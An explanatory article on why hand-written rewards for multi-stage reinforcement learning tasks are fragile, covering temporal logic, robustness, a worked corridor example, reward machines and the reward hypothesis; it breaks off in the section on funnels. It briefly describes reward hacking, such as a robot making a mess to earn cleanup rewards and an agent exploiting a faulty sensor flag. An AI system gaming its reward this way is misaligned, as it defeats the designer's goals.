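# Why hand-written rewards for multi-stage tasks become fragile as the tasks grow

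## What is a temporal task, and what must its reward do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to maximise its total reward. Engineers have used the method for board games, robot control and energy storage, among other things. They don't have to program the behaviour itself, but they still have to write a reward such that maximising it produces the behaviour they want.

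A temporal task is one whose success depends on the order or timing of events. For example, a courier robot may have to collect a parcel before going to the customer, or a vehicle may have to reach a depot by noon without ever entering a closed lane. In simpler tasks, reaching the goal is enough, whatever happened on the way. Designers usually write a separate reward by hand for each step of a temporal task, and these rewards become fragile as the number of steps grows.

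### States, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), complete the definition with a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the state: it must carry everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from the state it observes, and the agent's target is the return, the sum of the rewards over a run with later rewards discounted:

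$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it comes with the first action, 0.95 if it comes with the second, and $0.95^{16}$, or about 0.44, if it comes with the seventeenth. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Because the return includes later rewards, an optimal policy may choose an action with a lower immediate reward than another available action.

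A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and many sensible instructions do not fit that form. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives two everyday examples: always closing a door after opening it, and bringing coffee only after someone has asked for it. The delivered coffee looks the same whether or not anyone asked for it, so the reward must depend on an earlier event, which makes it non-Markovian. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams* (2023) writes such a reward as a function $r : (S \times A)^* \times S \to \mathbb{R}$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, and the star stands for a sequence of any length. The function maps the whole history to a single number.

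*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) traces decision processes with such rewards to work from the mid-1990s. Classical learning methods do not apply to these processes directly, as *Do It for HER* (2026) points out, but they do apply once the state records which parts of the task are done.

Rewards also differ in how often they arrive. A sparse reward comes rarely, such as 1 on success and 0 otherwise, while a dense reward comes at nearly every step. According to Booth and colleagues, the reward that exactly matches the true measure of a task is often sparse, and sparse rewards can be hard to learn from. An agent that never succeeds gets no information about which of its actions were good. Designers therefore add a shaping reward, which is an extra reward that guides learning towards the task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes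 the agent's total reward as the sum of the true reward and the shaping reward.

Reward hacking means gaining high reward in a way that the designer did not intend. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) repeats a well-known hypothetical example in which a robot that earns a reward each time it picks up trash may learn to make a mess first and then clean it up. In its discussion of "specification gaming", DeepMind (2020) attributes the fault to the task description rather than the learning algorithm. On that view, a better algorithm would not fix the problem, because it would find the mess-making policy sooner.

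### Writing down order and time

English is poorly suited to describing temporal tasks because it can leave the order of events unclear. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) point out that "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not prescribe an order. To avoid this ambiguity, engineers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. The best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes the order of events and has no clock.

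An LTL formula starts from simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". The connectives "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "or" ($\vee$) combine them, and temporal operators relate them to the rest of the run. "Eventually $p$", written $F\,p$, holds if $p$ is true now or at some later moment. "Always $p$", written $G\,p$, holds if $p$ is true now and at every later moment, so $G\,\neg p$ expresses a standing prohibition on $p$. "$p$ until $q$", written $p\;U\;q$, holds if $q$ comes true at some moment and $p$ is true at every moment before it. It is therefore false if $q$ never happens, even if $p$ is always true.

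Logicians first defined LTL for infinite runs. Training runs end, so work on rewards mostly uses variants for finite runs, in which "eventually" means before the run ends and "always" means until the run ends. A robot still on its way to the kitchen when the run ends has failed "eventually the kitchen", however close it came.

Even with these operators it is easy to write the wrong formula. Suppose the kitchen must come before the office. Menghi and colleagues show that an expert might write

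$$F(\text{kitchen} \wedge F\,\text{office}),$$

which requires a visit to the kitchen and, from then on, a visit to the office. A robot that goes to the office, then to the kitchen, then back to the office satisfies it. To forbid the early visit, the designer has to add a second condition, $\neg\text{office}\;U\;\text{kitchen}$: no office until the kitchen. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and distilled them into 22 reusable patterns, and the corrected formula is one of these, the "ordered visit".

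Plain LTL cannot express "within ten seconds" or "closer than 20 centimetres". Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds both. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, and its operators have time intervals. For example, $F_{[0,10]}(d < 0.2)$ means that the distance $d$ falls below 0.2 at some moment in the next ten time units. Timed logics can also combine deadlines with order. *MightyPPL* (2025), which works with a logic related to STL, includes a pattern for robots that must visit a list of locations in a given order within the next $m$ time units.

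Li and colleagues describe STL as requiring a time limit on every temporal operator. They object that a designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to choose one limit for opening the door, another for placing the bottle, and so on. If one of these limits is too tight for the robot's hardware, the robot may find no policy that satisfies the formula, even though it can do the job. Their variant of LTL for finite runs keeps the inequalities and makes the time limits optional.

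### How well a run satisfies a formula

A formula on its own gives a verdict of true or false. Inequalities allow something finer, since a distance can miss its limit by a little or by a lot. Robustness is a number that expresses by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to maximise it. Li and colleagues compute it from the inside of the formula outwards, by these rules:

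| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| $s < c$ | $c - s$ |
| not $p$ | minus the robustness of $p$ |
| $p$ and $q$ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| $p$ or $q$ | the larger of the two |
| always $p$ | the smallest value of $p$ over the run |
| eventually $p$ | the largest value of $p$ over the run |
| $p$ until $q$ | for each moment, the smallest of $q$'s value then and $p$'s values before it; of these results, the largest |

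The minimum appears where a formula requires several things to all hold, because the weakest one determines the result, and the maximum appears where one success is enough.

In a small example from Li and colleagues, the formula is "eventually $s$ is below 10", and the run has two steps, with $s = 11$ and then $s = 5$. The inequality $s < 10$ has robustness $10 - 11 = -1$ at the first step and $10 - 5 = 5$ at the second. "Eventually" takes the larger value, so the run has robustness 5. "Always $s$ is below 10" takes the smaller value, $-1$. A run satisfies a formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Robustness can therefore serve as a reward, but it is a property of a whole run, and in Li and colleagues' experiments the agent received it once, at the end.

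### The corridor

A small invented mission makes these ideas concrete. A robot stands in a row of numbered cells and can move one cell left, move one cell right or stay where it is. Location $A$ is cell 2, location $B$ is cell 12, and the robot starts at cell 9. The discount factor is 0.95. The mission is to reach $A$, then $B$, and not to enter $B$ before $A$. This is the ordered visit again:

$$\varphi = F(A \wedge F\,B) \;\wedge\; (\neg B\;U\;A)$$

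In words, the robot is eventually at $A$ and then eventually at $B$, and it is not at $B$ until it has been at $A$.

The shortest successful run takes 17 moves, seven left and then ten right. A robot that walks three cells right enters $B$ first, which violates the second half of the formula, so it can no longer complete the mission. If it then goes to $A$ and returns to $B$, for a total of 23 moves, it satisfies the first half but still violates the whole formula. An STL version could add a deadline of, for example, 20 moves, which would leave the robot three to spare. A deadline of 16 moves would make the mission impossible.

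The layout is deliberately awkward, with the forbidden location three cells from the start and the required one seven cells away in the opposite direction. With discounting, a reward of 1 for completing the mission on the 17th move is worth 0.44 at the start, while a reward of 1 for entering $B$ on the third move, the earliest possible, is worth 0.90. A reward that depends only on the current cell cannot enforce the order in which the robot visits the two locations.

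### Defining success and guiding learning

A reward must define success and guide the agent towards it while the agent is still incompetent. In the corridor, defining success looks easy, given some record of where the robot has been. The robot gets a reward of 1 when it completes the mission and nothing otherwise. But this reward gives little guidance. A robot that picks among its three actions at random, roughly as an untrained agent does, reaches $A$ before $B$ in only 30 per cent of runs and needs 31.5 moves on average to reach either. Even when it reaches $A$ first, it must still cross ten cells before it receives any reward. A designer who sees this will want to reward the robot for approaching $A$, but approaching $A$ is not part of success, and a run that ends next to $A$ has still failed.

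Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, gave the two jobs separate names. The objective reward expresses the designer's goals, and the internal reward is what the agent receives during learning. Most researchers assume the two are the same, which Sorg and colleagues call confounding them. They tested making the two rewards different on a simulated bird that looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and notices a worm only when standing on its cell. The designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

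When the bird was rewarded only for eating worms, it ate fewer than one in 100,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 600. Sorg and colleagues then searched for a better internal reward by adding a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place. The best combination weighted the bonus much more heavily than the worms, and with it the bird ate about 7,450. A bird with a proper memory of where it had already looked ate about 11,500.

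The guidance made up for a weakness of the learner. In a companion experiment, the bird saw the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The advantage vanished once it could plan eight steps, enough to reach food from anywhere in the grid. These are toy worlds, and a computer search chose the rewards. But the search worked only because Sorg and colleagues kept the count of worms separate from the bonus and judged every candidate reward by the count.

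People who write rewards by hand rarely keep the task's true reward separate from shaping, which is added to speed up learning. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In that process, the designer adjusts one function both to fit the task and to speed up learning. Knox and colleagues read 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 had mixed shaping into the reward and two more arguably had. The classification takes some judgement because there is no agreed true reward for driving, but the examples are clear. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

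*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the same habit as rewarding means as well as ends, which designers commonly do because dense rewards produce useful behaviour sooner. Standard textbooks advise against this. In their introduction to the field, Sutton and Barto tell readers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it, although Booth and colleagues point out that they break this rule themselves by adding an exploration bonus to one of the book's algorithms.

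Once the rewards for completing missions and for following guidance are added together, neither the learning algorithm nor a designer who looks only at the total can tell them apart. A rising return may mean that the agent completes more missions or that it collects more guidance rewards. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers define the true reward and any shaping reward separately, and report both returns. For a temporal task, this separation is necessary but not enough, because the right guidance depends on how much of the mission is complete. In the corridor, a reward for moving left helps the robot until it reaches $A$, but then holds it back from $B$.

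## Why can a fixed reward not enforce an order of steps?

A fixed reward has the same value for the same action in the same cell, however the robot got there. The corridor mission needs the robot to go left from cell 9 at the start of the run and right from it later. Provably, no fixed reward can make that the single best behaviour.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) states the standard theorem behind this limit: every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. A deterministic policy does not choose at random, and a stationary policy makes the same choice every time it is in the same state. Such a policy can be optimal because the rewards still available from a state, such as cell 9, do not depend on how the robot reached it, so an action that is best on one visit is best on every visit.

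Now let the state be the robot's cell. To reach $A$ and then $B$, the robot must step left out of cell 9 and later step right out of it. A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same action in cell 9, so the robot reaches at most one of $A$ and $B$, and no such policy completes the mission. Yet for every fixed reward, one of these policies is optimal, so it earns at least as much as any policy that completes the mission.

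A fixed reward can make the intended policy tie with others. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, but then completing the mission earns no more than doing anything else. Randomness does not help either. A robot that chooses left or right at random in cell 9 will sometimes complete the mission, but choosing at random is optimal only if both directions are equally good there, and in that case some policy that always goes right earns just as much.

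Agents often have this limited view. In a grid task from *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), the agent receives an image of the grid at each step. The image shows whether the agent is standing on an item, but not which items it has visited.

### The corridor in numbers

Suppose the designer pays 1 for every move that leaves the robot in $A$ or $B$, including a move that consists of staying there, and lets the run continue indefinitely. With the discount factor of 0.95, three natural plans earn the following returns:

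| Plan | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to $B$ and stay | $0.95^{2}/0.05$ | 18.1 |
| Go to $A$ and stay | $0.95^{6}/0.05$ | 14.7 |
| Go to $A$, then to $B$, and stay | $0.95^{6} + 0.95^{16}/0.05$ | 9.5 |

The intended plan ranks last. An agent following it receives one reward at $A$, then none for nine moves, and receives steady rewards only from the 17th move on.

Giving $A$ and $B$ different rewards only changes which wrong plan returns the most. If each move that ends in $A$ earns $a$ and each move that ends in $B$ earns $b$, the intended plan returns $0.735a + 8.80b$. It beats going straight to $B$, which returns $18.05b$, only if $a > 12.6b$. It beats staying in $A$, which returns $14.70a$, only if $a < 0.63b$. If $b$ is positive or zero, no $a$ satisfies both conditions. If $b$ is negative, the values of $a$ that satisfy both are also negative, so the robot does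 best by avoiding both locations and earning nothing. The theorem also covers rewards for other cells or for particular moves.

### Rewards for behaviour over time

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied this problem in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), before most of the reinforcement learning literature on it. They studied it for planning, where a program computes a policy from a known model instead of learning one by trial and error. Their main example is the robot that should bring coffee only on request, with a possible time limit of $k$ steps. They observe that the Markov model usually fits a robot's movements easily but becomes unnatural for rewards.

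They propose attaching rewards to formulas instead of states. The designer writes a list of formulas $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ with a number $r_i$ for each, and at every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. The formulas refer to the past, because whether an agent has earned a reward should depend on what has already happened. "Once $p$", written $O\,p$, holds if $p$ is true now or was true at some earlier step. "Previously $p$", written $Y\,p$, holds if $p$ was true one step ago. "$p$ since $q$" holds if $q$ was true at some step and $p$ has been true at every step after it.

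A designer who writes rewards this way has to be precise about instructions that already sound clear. Bacchus and colleagues list several things that "reward goal $G$" could mean. The last column of the table applies each meaning to the corridor, where the goal is $B$, the reward is 1, and the robot goes straight to $B$ and stays there.

| Meaning | Formula | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Every step at which $G$ holds | $G$ | 18.1 |
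| Only the first time | $G \wedge \neg Y\,O\,G$ | 0.90 |
| Every step from the first time on | $O\,G$ | 18.1 |
| Only after $k$ steps without $G$ | $G \wedge \neg(Y\,G \vee \cdots \vee Y^k G)$ | 0.90 |

The two meanings that give 18.1 still lead to different behaviour. A robot that earns a reward for every step at $B$ has to stay there, while one that earns a reward for ever having reached $B$ can leave. The last meaning rewards the robot at most once in $k$ steps. With $k = 4$, the robot does better to step out of $B$, wait and come back every fifth move, which returns 4.0, than to stand still. A designer who writes only "reward $G$" has chosen one of these behaviours, perhaps without noticing.

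For requests, the designer can also choose to reward every step at which the goal holds after a command, only the first such step, or only a response within $k$ steps. Several formulas together can make the reward depend on how quickly the agent responds. It then receives $r_1 + r_2 + r_3$ for responding in one step, $r_2 + r_3$ for two and $r_3$ for three.

The corridor mission is also easy to write in this language. The robot should earn 1 when it is at $B$, has been at $A$, and has not been at $B$ before:

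$$B \wedge O\,A \wedge \neg Y\,O\,B$$

This formula is true at one moment of the intended run, the 17th move, and never true in a run that visits $B$ first.

### Putting the past into the state

If a reward depends on earlier steps, planning algorithms and classical learning methods can use it only when the state includes the relevant history. A designer can add that history by hand, but Bacchus and colleagues say that doing this well takes considerable cleverness, so they give an algorithm that does it automatically.

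Its basic operation, regression, takes a formula that must be true now, together with the current state, and computes what must have been true one step earlier. For example, if the formula is "the robot has been at $A$" and the robot is at $A$ now, the formula is true whatever happened earlier. If the robot is somewhere else, it must already have been at $A$ by the previous step. By repeating this operation, the algorithm can collect the facts about the past that may affect a later reward.

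It then starts from each state with an empty history and attaches a label recording which of those facts hold. From each labelled state it follows every possible transition, works out the next label, and adds any new combination of state and label. When there are no new combinations left to add, it assigns the rewards, which now depend only on the labelled state. An optional last step merges labelled states whose differences don't affect future rewards.

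Bacchus and colleagues prove that the labelled process is equivalent to the original. Each run of the original has exactly one labelled counterpart that starts from an empty history, with the same probabilities and rewards. An optimal policy for the labelled process is therefore optimal for the original task. The agent doesn't have to store its whole history, since it can update the label from each state it observes.

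In the corridor, the label has to record which of $A$ and $B$ the robot has visited. After merging, three stages remain: neither visited, $A$ visited but not $B$, and $B$ visited. Cell 9 is now a different state before and after the visit to $A$, so a stationary policy can go left there before the visit and right after it. With a reward of 1 for the formula above, the intended run returns 0.44, going straight to $B$ returns 0, and every slower way of completing the mission returns less than the intended run. Completing the mission is therefore optimal, and the theorem used earlier to rule it out now guarantees that a stationary policy can do it.

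Some rewards require many labels. In one of the paper's examples, two yes-or-no facts $P$ and $Q$ give four states, and the agent earns a reward if $Q$ is true now and $P$ was true two steps ago. The expanded process has 12 states. If the reward depends on what was true $n$ steps ago, the agent has to remember the last $n$ values, which takes $2^n$ labels. Bacchus and colleagues accept this growth because a good policy needs the information in such cases. The label "has been at $A$" needs only one bit, however long the run lasts.

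A year later, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, described the state by a set of variables instead of listing the expanded states. They added variables for the temporal facts, each with a rule that computes its next value from the current values of all the variables. The added variables may keep more history than necessary, but the planning algorithm can often ignore irrelevant history. Suppose a robot earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If the weather makes every delivery too risky, a good policy won't attempt one, so the planner can ignore when the order came in.

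Both methods assume that someone has supplied the reward formulas and a model of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) points out that a learning agent with a fixed set of state variables may have neither. Its algorithms let the agent learn which features of its history to add to the state. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) also has the agent learn a finite-state model of the reward, and argues that history-dependent tasks may be more common in practice than Markovian ones.

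### Which tasks can a Markov reward express?

Order is one example of a wider limitation. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of defining a task when the environment and its states are given: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

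A simple example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the robot's position. The four acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down", and a reward would have to make all four better than every other policy. But if "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, a policy that goes left in some cells and up in others is optimal too.

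The proof uses an even smaller case with two states and two actions. The agent must use a different action in each state, so two policies are acceptable and the two that repeat an action are not. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, which makes the unacceptable policies optimal too. A Markov reward cannot make the value of an action in one state depend on which of two optimal actions the agent chose in the other. The corridor has a similar difficulty because the right action in cell 9 depends on whether the robot has already been to cell 2.

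For finite environments, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies were less alike. The results show that tasks with no suitable reward are not confined to a few contrived examples, but they don't show how often such tasks arise in practice, because the environments were tiny and the tasks were random.

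In this framework a policy is a deterministic rule from states to actions. No such rule completes the corridor mission, so only the ranking of runs can describe it. However, the theorem about stationary policies assumes that runs have no set end, so fixing their length changes the problem. Suppose every run lasts exactly 20 moves and the robot can see how many are left. The robot gets a reward of 0.1 for stepping right out of $A$ and 1 for entering $B$, and a penalty of 2 for every action taken in $B$. Entering $B$ early now gives a net loss, because the robot's next action there is penalized, while entering on the last move brings no penalty. The best plan visits $A$ and then enters $B$ on move 20, for a return of 0.51, against 0.38 for waiting and entering $B$ without visiting $A$.

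The fixed reward in this example does enforce the order, because the robot's state includes a clock. Cell 9 with 20 moves left is therefore a different state from cell 9 with 4 moves left. The drawback is that the robot puts off $B$ until the last possible moment.

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any single deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some Markov reward. For example, a designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes. But Skalse and Abate consider making the policy optimal too weak a standard, because a learning algorithm rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment. A useful reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly, and they identify three kinds of task for which a Markov reward usually can't.

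A single Markov reward can reproduce a designer's ranking over several objectives only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of their separate rewards. It can't, in general, express "meet the safety threshold first, then maximise speed", or "maximise whichever of the two totals is lower". A designer may also be averse to risk, and prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Skalse and Abate show that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can turn the original return into one of the standard risk-averse measures.

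The third kind concerns what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which return is possible and write a reward for that environment. But no single reward works across all environments, and adding a record of the agent's past would not change this. LTL can't express the instruction either, as Skalse and Abate note, because its formulas describe only what actually happens.

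### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the related claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their claim concerns what maximising a reward can produce. It does not imply that every task has a reward that depends only on the robot's current cell, so the corridor example doesn't refute it.

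The reward hypothesis itself is more vulnerable, and *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, by Skalse and Abate, rejects it because of the same three kinds of task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) replies with conditions under which the hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including uncertain ones, and proves that a Markov reward can represent those preferences exactly when they satisfy five conditions. This version of the hypothesis allows the discount factor to vary with what the agent observes and does.

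Four of the conditions come from the classical theory of expected utility. Every pair of options must be comparable, and the preferences must contain no cycles. Mixing two options with the same third option must not change which is better. If an option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as it. These four conditions are enough to guarantee that some reward fits the preferences. If $u(h)$ is the value of a history $h$, the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in $u$, but computing that reward may require remembering the entire run.

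The fifth condition makes the reward Markov. Putting the same event before two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but it must not reverse a preference or create one where there was none. The corridor mission breaks this rule. After a visit to $A$, walking to $B$ is better than staying away from it, because it completes the mission. Without that visit, walking to $B$ is no better than staying away, and it makes the mission impossible to complete.

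Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the state may include. Abel and colleagues keep the state fixed in their 2021 paper to study what a Markov reward can express in a given environment. They acknowledge that rewards could depend on history, but ask whether the state would then have to change too, and warn that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state example to a violation of the fifth condition, and cite later work by Abel and others that resolves it by constructing a richer state. The two groups are not really opposed, since Abel and Dabney co-wrote both papers.

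Bowling and colleagues describe a risk-averse case with the same remedy. An agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total reward heavily enough, the agent should choose the value it did not receive the first time. It can do so only if its state records the first reward.

Adding information to the state does not make every goal expressible as a Markov reward. A constrained task, which asks for the highest reward subject to a limit on something else, can violate two of the four classical conditions. Bowling and colleagues give a small example in which mixing in a third option reverses the preference, and no record of the past fixes this. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, but the reward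 hypothesis requires a single number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan conclude that a designer who writes a Markov reward has accepted all five conditions and should check that they suit the goal.

For a mission like the corridor, the missing information is what the robot has already done, and a small record of that history is enough. The robot needs this record as well as the reward, either in what it observes or in what it can remember. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does, so she could reward $B$ only after $A$ while the robot observes just its current cell. The rewards would then be correct, but a robot with a deterministic policy and no memory would still do the same thing on every visit to cell 9.

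## How can a reward change as a mission proceeds?

The corridor robot should earn a reward for reaching $A$ first and then another for reaching $B$. A designer can make the reward change based on the time, flags that record events, a small automaton called a reward machine, or a limit that tightens during the run. Each method needs some memory, and the robot's policy needs access to that memory.

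### Switching by the clock

The simplest method is a timetable. Suppose the designer expects the robot to have visited $A$ well before move 20. If $x_k$ is the robot's cell after move $k$, the reward for that move is

$$R_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k < 20 \text{ and } x_k = A \\ 1 & \text{if } k \ge 20 \text{ and } x_k = B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This requires no memory beyond a counter of moves. With the usual discount factor of 0.95 and a run that never ends, the best plan is to go to $A$, stay there until move 19 and then walk to $B$, for a return of 11.9. Going straight to $B$ and waiting for move 20 returns 7.5. The robot therefore visits the locations in the right order, but it reaches $B$ on move 29, twelve moves later than necessary.

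A delay can reverse the ranking of the two routes. If something holds the robot in cell 9 for the first seven moves, it can still reach $A$ on move 14. But visiting $A$ now returns 7.48, less than the 7.55 for going straight to $B$ and waiting. From move 20 on, the robot earns the same reward at $B$ whether or not it has been to $A$.

Changing the time of the switch doesn't solve this. If the rewards for $B$ begin on move 13 or earlier, the best plan skips $A$ even without a delay. If they begin later, the robot visits $A$ but stays there until the switch, and reaches $B$ on move 23 at the earliest. Neither version meets a deadline of 20 moves. The designer can instead keep the switch at move 20 and double the reward for $B$, which makes the robot leave $A$ in time to reach $B$ on move 20, but then a delay of only four moves is enough to make skipping $A$ the better plan.

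### Switching by flags

A flag is a stored yes-or-no value. In the corridor, a flag $f$ can start at 0 and change to 1 when the robot enters $A$. Using the value of $f$ before each move, the reward becomes

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f = 0 \text{ and the robot enters } A \\ 1 & \text{if } f = 1 \text{ and the move ends in } B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This takes one bit of memory. The intended plan returns 9.5, while going straight to $B$ and staying there returns nothing. A delay at the start reduces all later rewards by the same factor, so it doesn't change which plan is best.

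The reward is now only as reliable as the flag. Suppose the sensor that detects $A$ also responds in cell 8, one step from the start. The robot can step left, set the flag, and turn round, for a return of 17.3 without visiting $A$. Or suppose the designer programs the flag to clear when the robot leaves $A$. The flag is then 0 when the robot reaches $B$, so $B$ gives no reward. The best plan is to step out of $A$ and back in forever, for a return of 7.5.

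One flag is also not enough to enforce the rule against entering $B$ before $A$. A robot that visits $B$, then $A$, then $B$ again breaks this rule but still collects both rewards, so the designer needs a second flag to record the violation. With $n$ flags there are up to $2^n$ combinations, and the designer has to decide what the robot should earn in each one that can occur.

### Reward machines

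A reward machine puts these decisions in one place. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* as a finite-state device that specifies the reward and makes its structure available to the learning algorithm. Their later paper, *Reward Machines* (2020), defines it with five parts, $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$. $U$ is a finite set of machine states, which correspond to the stages of the mission, and $u_0$ is the first of them. $F$ is a set of terminal states, which end the run. The transition function $\delta_u$ gives the next stage from the current stage and the events that just occurred, and $\delta_r$ gives the reward.

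The machine also needs a labelling function, which turns each move into a list of events such as "the robot is at $A$". A simple reward machine outputs a number for each transition. In the general version, each stage has its own reward function, so the designer can also include, for example, a penalty for using too much force.

A simple reward machine for the corridor has two ordinary stages and two terminal ones:

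| Stage before the move | Event | Stage after the move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: $A$ not yet visited | neither $A$ nor $B$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | $A$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | $B$ | failed | 0 |
| $u_1$: $A$ visited | not $B$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | $B$ | done | 1 |

In a good run, the robot walks left for six moves and the stage remains $u_0$. On move 7 it enters $A$ and the stage becomes $u_1$. It passes through cell 9 again on move 14, still in $u_1$, then completes the mission by entering $B$ on move 17 and earns 1. In a bad run, the robot walks right through cells 10 and 11 in stage $u_0$, enters $B$ on move 3, and fails with a return of 0.

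The robot's position and the stage together form an augmented state. If $S$ is the set of environment states, the augmented states are the pairs in $S \times U$, plus the terminal ones. They serve the same purpose as the labelled states of Bacchus and colleagues, but here the designer writes the stages and transitions directly.

Because the learner has the transition table, it can learn about every stage from one real move. Suppose the robot steps from cell 11 into $B$ before it has visited $A$. The run has failed, but according to the table, the same step in $u_1$ would have completed the mission and earned 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues generate such counterfactual experiences after every action and train on them along with the real one. In all of their experiments, this method learned better than the same algorithm trained on the augmented state alone.

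They also tried training a separate policy for each transition, with a bonus for reaching the next stage as quickly as possible. On a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points, this method completed about six laps in 1,000 steps, while the counterfactual method completed nine. The robot trained with separate policies ran at full speed into each point and overshot, because its current policy's reward didn't account for the need to turn round. On a second task, the robot had to pass five points in a row and earned the main reward only at the last. The separate policies did best on this task because each got its bonus much sooner.

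A reward machine can therefore represent the order of a mission exactly and still give little guidance. The corridor machine's reward, for example, is sparse. The designer can add a reward for approaching $A$ in $u_0$ and one for approaching $B$ in $u_1$, but each added reward is another choice the designer can get wrong.

The machine also depends on its labels, and it fails in the same way as a flag if the labelling function reports $A$ in cell 8. Because the machine has a finite number of stages, it can't count events without limit. In the corridor, where every move takes the same time, a machine can count to 20 by having a separate stage for each move. That becomes unwieldy for long deadlines, and it doesn't work when actions can take any length of time. *About Time* (2025) therefore adds clocks to the machine and lets the agent choose how long to wait.

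Some timed rules need several clocks at once. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must return to a region within one time unit whenever it leaves. The reward machine keeps a list of stages with clock readings, and can add an entry when the agent leaves the region. This list is much smaller than a full history of the run, but it can still grow without limit, so Bozkurt et al. cap its length and count any part of the task that no longer fits as failed.

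Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) raise a different objection in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, that a single stage leaves out much of how the agent reached it. They propose marking each part of an LTL formula as true, false or open as the run proceeds. In the bad corridor run, "no $B$ until $A$" becomes false on move 3, while "eventually $A$, then eventually $B$" remains open. For the same run, the reward machine above records only "failed". The paper presents this tracking as a basis for future rewards and leaves extensive experiments to later work.

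### Funnels

The methods so far change what the robot earns a reward for. A funnel changes how much error the designer tolerates, starting with a wide limit and tightening it with time. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, use it for tasks with time limits. The width of the funnel at time $t$ is

$$w(t) = (w_0 - w_\infty)\,e^{-lt} + w_\infty,$$

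and the reward is

$$r_t = \rho(s_t) + w(t) - \rho_{\max}.$$

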